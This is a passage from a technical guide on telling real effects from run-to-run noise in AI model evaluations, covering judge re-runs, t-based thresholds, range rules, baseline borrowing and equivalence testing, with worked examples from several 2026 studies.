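When a grader is the source of the noise, the evaluator can keep the answers fixed and rerun only the grader. Epstein (2026) did this in *Thumb on the scale* with 378 actions from nine games of a policy exercise run by an AI judge. For each action, the player claims some odds of success, the judge sets a difficulty, and a die roll determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same, so an outcome could change only if the judge ruled differently.

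The judge could adjust a difficulty set by the rules under one method and chose the difficulty itself under the other. Epstein then compared the re-runs with the effects of changing the judge and changing the harness, the software the evaluator uses to call the judge. One harness sent the model a plain request, and the other ran an agent session with its own instructions and tools.

| What changed | Outcomes changed, judge adjusts the rules | Outcomes changed, judge decides alone |
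|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Opus 5 re-run) | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Nothing (Gemini 3.1 Pro re-run) | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Judge (Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Harness (Opus 5) | 5.0% | 14.6% |

Letting the judge decide alone more than doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's noise floor and raised Opus 5's more than fivefold. The exercise has no correct answers to check against, so these figures can't show which method is more accurate.

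Most of the 17.5% disagreement after a change of judge comes from the noise of the two judges. If one judge passes an action with probability a and the other with probability b, they disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). This equals the average of their self-disagreement rates, 2a(1 − a) and 2b(1 − b), plus (a − b)². Epstein therefore uses the average of the two noise floors as the baseline and treats any excess as a real difference between the judges. The baseline is 4.4% when the judge adjusts the rules and 14.7% when it decides alone, which leaves excesses of 3.3 and 2.8 points. An excess of 3 points corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.17 in the probability of passing an action.

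Nine games are too few to confirm even that. When Epstein calculated intervals by leaving out one game at a time, both included zero. The floors are also imperfect. Epstein repeated Opus 5 only in the agent session, never with the plain requests used in the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the change of harness has no complete floor. The repeats came six weeks after the first runs, so they may also reflect changes the providers made to the models. When the judge decided alone, changing the harness altered slightly fewer outcomes than re-running the agent session did, so those results show no sign of a harness effect.

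A floor for single rulings also doesn't show how stable the exercise's conclusions are. One published finding, that new AI agents resumed their predecessors' work in six of the nine games, depended on only 15 rulings. Re-running a judge changed the number of games in all four comparisons, once upward and three times downward. Another finding, that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every judge's first run, and the count fell to eight in one of the four repeats. To find the floor for a conclusion, the evaluator has to recompute that conclusion from each re-run.

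## When is an effect larger than the noise floor?

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once with each of two prompts, and it scores 82 with the first and 85 with the second. The scores would probably differ a little even if the prompts were equally good, so the evaluator needs to know how large a difference chance alone can produce.

### The smallest difference that counts

If a single run has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation √2 × s, because variances add. If the noise is normally distributed, chance produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard deviations, in either direction, only 5% of the time. The smallest difference that counts as an effect is therefore 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s. Averaging n runs per condition lowers this threshold to 1.96 × √(2/n) × s.

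The 1.96 is correct only if s is known. An evaluator who estimates s needs a larger multiplier, taken from Student's t distribution. If s is estimated from three earlier re-rolls, the multiplier is 4.30 and the limit for two new single runs rises to 6.1s. With five runs per condition and s estimated from all ten, the multiplier is 2.31 and the limit is 2.31 × √(2/5) × s, or 1.46s. *DecoyCount*'s pooled SD has 36 degrees of freedom, so its limit should be 2.87s, only slightly more than the 2.77s it used.

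The table gives the limits in points for s = 1.5.

| Runs per condition | s known | s estimated from the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | – |
| 2 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The 3-point gain from 82 to 85 is below the noise floor with one run per prompt, but above it when each score is the mean of five runs.

These limits control false positives, but a true effect exactly at the limit is missed about half the time. If s is known, a comparison of two single runs has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if the effect is at least 3.96s, or 5.9 points in this example.

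### Larger than any re-roll difference

Some evaluators skip the formula and count an effect as real if it is larger than any difference they have seen between re-rolls. Suppose they have m such differences. If the new condition has no effect, its difference is one more draw from the same distribution, and each of the m + 1 differences is equally likely to be the largest. The false-positive rate is therefore 1/(m + 1), which is 25% with three re-roll differences and 5% with 19.

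The 19 differences must be independent of one another and of the new one, so they take 38 re-rolls, two for each difference. They must also be comparable to the new one, so differences between single runs are a poor basis for judging a difference between means of five runs, which varies much less.

Five re-rolls give ten pairwise differences, and putting m = 10 into the formula gives a false-positive rate of 9%. This is too low because the differences share runs, and at most two pairs can be formed without reusing a run. If the noise is normally distributed, two new runs of an unchanged condition differ by more than the range of the five re-rolls about 16% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 11 re-rolls. The t-based limit gives 5% with any number of re-rolls from two up, so there is little reason to prefer the shortcut.

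### A rule with three verdicts

*Beyond Leaderboards*, which tests models in particular business applications, uses a much stricter shortcut. The evaluator repeats both conditions and calculates the range of each (the best score minus the worst). If the difference between the two means exceeds the sum of the ranges, the verdict is "effect". If it doesn't, but a Welch test (a t-test that allows the conditions to have different standard deviations) is significant at the 5% level, the verdict is "suggestive", which isn't enough to justify changing the system. Anything else is "no result". A comparison of single runs gets no verdict and is labelled "unreplicated".

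Under this rule, an apparent gain of 18.7 points failed because the spread between repeats was 20.3 points, while a gain of 17.4 points on another measure passed because the spread there was only 12.3. In a third case, two repetitions that were supposed to be identical gave estimated effects of +23.3 and −9.3, so someone who had seen only the first would have reported a large improvement.

Reversals like this are common when the true effect is small compared with the noise. In the paper's simulations with five runs per condition, two replications showed effects in opposite directions 34% of the time when the true effect was half a standard deviation, 11% of the time when it was one standard deviation, and almost never when it was two.

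The simulations also show how often the rule misses a real effect. The table gives the share of simulated comparisons in which each test found an effect, with the true difference measured in standard deviations of a single run.

| True difference | Range rule, 5 runs | Welch test, 5 runs | Range rule, 10 runs | Welch test, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 4.4% | under 0.1% | 4.7% |
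| 1 | 0.1% | 27% | under 0.1% | 56% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 77% | under 0.1% | 99% |
| 4 | 33% | 99.9% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 6 | 84% | 100% | 47% | 100% |

The range rule becomes less sensitive as the evaluator collects more data, because the range of a set of scores tends to grow with every run. To have 80% power, it needs a true difference of 4.65 standard deviations with three runs per condition, 5.78 with five and 7.17 with ten. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, going from five runs to ten raises the detectable effect from 8.7 to 10.8 points, while for the Welch test it falls from 3.1 to 2.0. As with the strict minimum, a developer is more likely to get a favourable verdict by running fewer repeats.

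Most of the true differences that the range rule misses receive the "suggestive" verdict. With five runs per condition and a true difference of two standard deviations, about 75% of comparisons receive it. But an evaluator with that many runs could instead use an ordinary t-test, which has a known false-positive rate. The range rule is easier to defend with three runs, where its simulated false-positive rate is 1.2% and any t-test would rely on a very imprecise estimate of the noise.

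*Beyond Leaderboards* also simulates applying one fixed threshold, twice a reference standard deviation, to every measure, with five runs per condition. A measure twice as noisy as the reference shows a false effect 11.5% of the time. A measure half as noisy as the reference almost never does, but the threshold misses real effects on it that a t-test would easily detect.

### Borrowing the floor from a baseline

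Repeating every condition can be expensive. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of making coding agents cheaper to run: a tool for searching code by its structure, written advice composed by a model, and written advice composed by the researchers. They tried each method with four agents on two benchmarks. Running all 24 combinations and the eight baselines three times each would have taken 96 runs and cost about $7,500.

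They made 66 runs instead, with three for each baseline, three for each of nine of the 24 combinations, and one for each of the other 15. To judge a single run, they used the standard deviation s from the matching baseline and called a change "robust" if it was at least 1.90s. This threshold is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the single run and the mean of the three baseline runs. The variance of that difference is s² + s²/3, so the threshold is 1.645 × √(1 + 1/3) × s, or about 1.90s.

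The multiplier 1.645 is the one-sided 5% limit for a known standard deviation, but s is estimated from only three runs. The correct multiplier is 2.92, which raises the threshold from 1.90s to 3.37s. With the threshold at 1.90s, a method that doesn't change the cost has about a 12% chance of appearing as a robust saving and another 12% chance of appearing as a robust increase.

The largest effects pass at either threshold, 1.90s or 3.37s, where s is the baseline's standard deviation. The researchers' advice cut one agent's costs by 41.7%, which is 7.7s. The smallest robust saving, 7.9%, is only 2.9s in its setting, so it passes at the lower threshold and fails at the higher one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an s estimated from three runs has a relative error of about 52%. They report that every robust single-run result still passes if s is inflated by half, but this raises the threshold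 only from 1.90s to 2.85s.

A better remedy, which needs no extra runs, is to pool the eight baselines. Assuming they are equally noisy, the pooled standard deviation is about 4.8% of the cost, with 16 degrees of freedom. A cost change from a single run must then be at least about 9.7% to exceed the noise floor, and six of the nine robust single-run cost changes are that large.

Borrowing also assumes that the new method leaves the noise unchanged. Hu and colleagues checked this with the nine combinations they had repeated. In eight, the standard deviation of the cost was between 0.28 and 1.38 times the baseline's, and in the ninth it was 2.39 times. With three runs on each side, a ratio above 2.39 occurs about 15% of the time even when the noise is identical, so the check could have detected only a very large change.

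The choice of which combinations to repeat was sensible. Of the nine, six used the agent that was cheapest to run, one used the noisiest, and two had borderline results after a single run. One borderline case paired the researchers' advice with Claude Code. The two extra runs lowered Hu and colleagues' threshold for it from 15.9% to 11.2%, and the average saving of 13.9% exceeded that. A t-test on the six runs gives t ≈ 2.2, which is just significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one.

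### Effects above the floor

An effect larger than the re-roll noise floor would probably appear again if the evaluator repeated the evaluation. It may still depend on which items were used, because re-rolls don't reduce item noise.

Wang calculates how large a gap between two models must be to exceed the noise on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models solve about half of them. The gap must be about 12 points if an evaluator runs each model once and treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to about 8 points. Averaging many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4 points, and further runs can't reduce it much more because the remaining noise comes from the choice of problems. An evaluator with enough runs could therefore find a 1-point gap that is several times the re-roll floor, the noise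 from rerunning the same problems, but is weak evidence of a difference on other programming problems.

Averaging each item's difference over the runs, then testing across items, accounts for variation both between runs and between items. In Wang's study, two versions of a coding model were 1.7 standard errors apart with one answer per task. Averaging the answers from five successive training checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence that it is real.

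An effect larger than the noise floor can still come from a grading mistake. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied programs that a decompiler had translated from machine code back into readable source. A decompiler can't recover the original variable names, so Asjad had Claude Sonnet 5 supply new names and comments, then tested whether the code still worked. At first the rewritten code seemed to pass about 20 percentage points less often than the decompiler's own output. Repeating the test would have reproduced this loss every time, because faults in the testing software caused it. For example, the software couldn't link functions that the model had renamed, although the prompt had asked for new names. After the corrections, 75 of 125 rewritten programs passed, compared with 77 of 125 originals.

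### Effects below the floor

If a difference is below the noise floor, the true effect may be zero or merely small. To claim that two conditions perform equally well, the evaluator has to state a margin in advance and show that the true difference lies inside it. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is above the negative margin and the other to show that it is below the positive margin. Both tests must pass, so this is an intersection-union test like Berger's fabric inspection, and each test can use the full 5% level. In practice, the evaluator checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

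Suppose s is 1.5 points and two prompts, with five runs each, have means 0.5 points apart. The difference is well below the 2.2-point limit, so there is no sign of an effect. The 90% interval for the difference is 0.5 ± 1.8, or −1.3 to 2.3, so the evaluator can claim that the prompts are within 3 points of each other on these items, but not that they are within 2. Even if the prompts were truly equal and s were known, the evaluator would need 10 runs per prompt for an 80% chance of certifying a 2-point margin, and 39 for a 1-point margin.

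In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and none was published with the item-by-item results for the tasks concerned, which readers would need to run the test themselves. Singh finds the claims unsupported by the evidence published with them, but doesn't call any of them false.

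Singh also compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which store a model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. Both use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh tested both methods with the same five samples on eight combinations of model and benchmark. In 5 of the 8 combinations, the better-scoring method changed with the sample, so the result of a single comparison would have depended partly on which sample was drawn.

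The disagreement between samples in 5 of 8 combinations doesn't show that the methods are equivalent either. If the methods were exactly equal on a given set of items, each sample would be equally likely to favour either one, and all five samples would agree only about 6% of the time. They agreed in three of the eight combinations, which is more than chance would predict, so one method probably has a real advantage in some of them.

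In one of the eight, the model Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems, AWQ scored 0.58 points lower than GPTQ. The two versions gave different right-or-wrong results on 17.7% of the problems, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled. The 95% interval for the difference, −2.24 to +1.34 points, includes zero, so there is no clear effect. But it also extends below −2, so a reader who cares about a 2-point difference can't treat the methods as equal.

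Singh calculates how many items an equivalence test needs from the rate d at which the two versions' results differ. For a margin M, the formula is (1.645 + 0.84)² × d/M². With d = 0.177 and a margin of 2 points, it gives 2,730 items, nearly three times the number tested. This is still too few for the intended 80% power, because 0.84 gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power, but both have to succeed. When the true difference is zero, each fails 20% of the time and they never fail together, so the overall power is only 60%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises the overall power to 80% and increases the requirement to about 3,780 items.

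The same correction adds about 38% to Singh's planning figures for other benchmarks. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the number of items needed rises from 2,164 to about 3,000 for a 2-point margin, and from 8,656 to about 12,000 for a 1-point margin. Showing equality within a fraction of a point would require far more items than most benchmarks have.

### Re-running a null result

Asjad's main result was also a null. To test whether the model inferred variable names from the code it was given, Asjad scrambled the information in the decompiler's placeholder names, such as which parts of a function use the same variable. The model's names were about as similar to the originals as they were before the scrambling. Asjad called this a bounded null, meaning that the experiment had at most an 80% chance of detecting effects below a stated size.

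After an accident destroyed some of the result files, Asjad repeated that half of the study with identical inputs. The verdicts on the planned hypotheses all stayed the same, but the bound for 12 of the functions widened by 44%, from 0.039 to 0.056, and one secondary comparison was significant in only one of the two executions. A change of that size isn't surprising for the bound, which is proportional to a standard deviation estimated from 12 functions. The 95% interval for such an estimate runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 times its value.

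On this similarity scale, the gap between chance and an acceptable synonym is about 0.20, so a bound of 0.056 still allows an effect of more than a quarter of that gap. Testing all 20 functions lowered the bound to 0.047, but Asjad kept the wider figure because the 20-function result came from a single execution. The confidence interval is more useful than either bound. For all 20 functions it runs from −0.034 to +0.030, so someone who had declared a margin of 0.04 in advance could have claimed equivalence.

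More data also removed two apparent effects. With 12 textbook functions and 12 newly written ones, the decompiler's type labels seemed to improve the names in both sets (p = 0.021 and 0.034). With all 25 textbook functions and all 20 new ones, the p-values rose to 0.65 and 0.123. Asjad made six comparisons. If they were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 26%.

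The original plan had the opposite problem. It called for a signed-rank test on five functions, but the smallest two-sided p-value possible with five functions is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so no effect, however large, could have met the required 0.05 threshold. Anyone planning a small number of runs should first calculate this minimum to check that the test can detect an effect.
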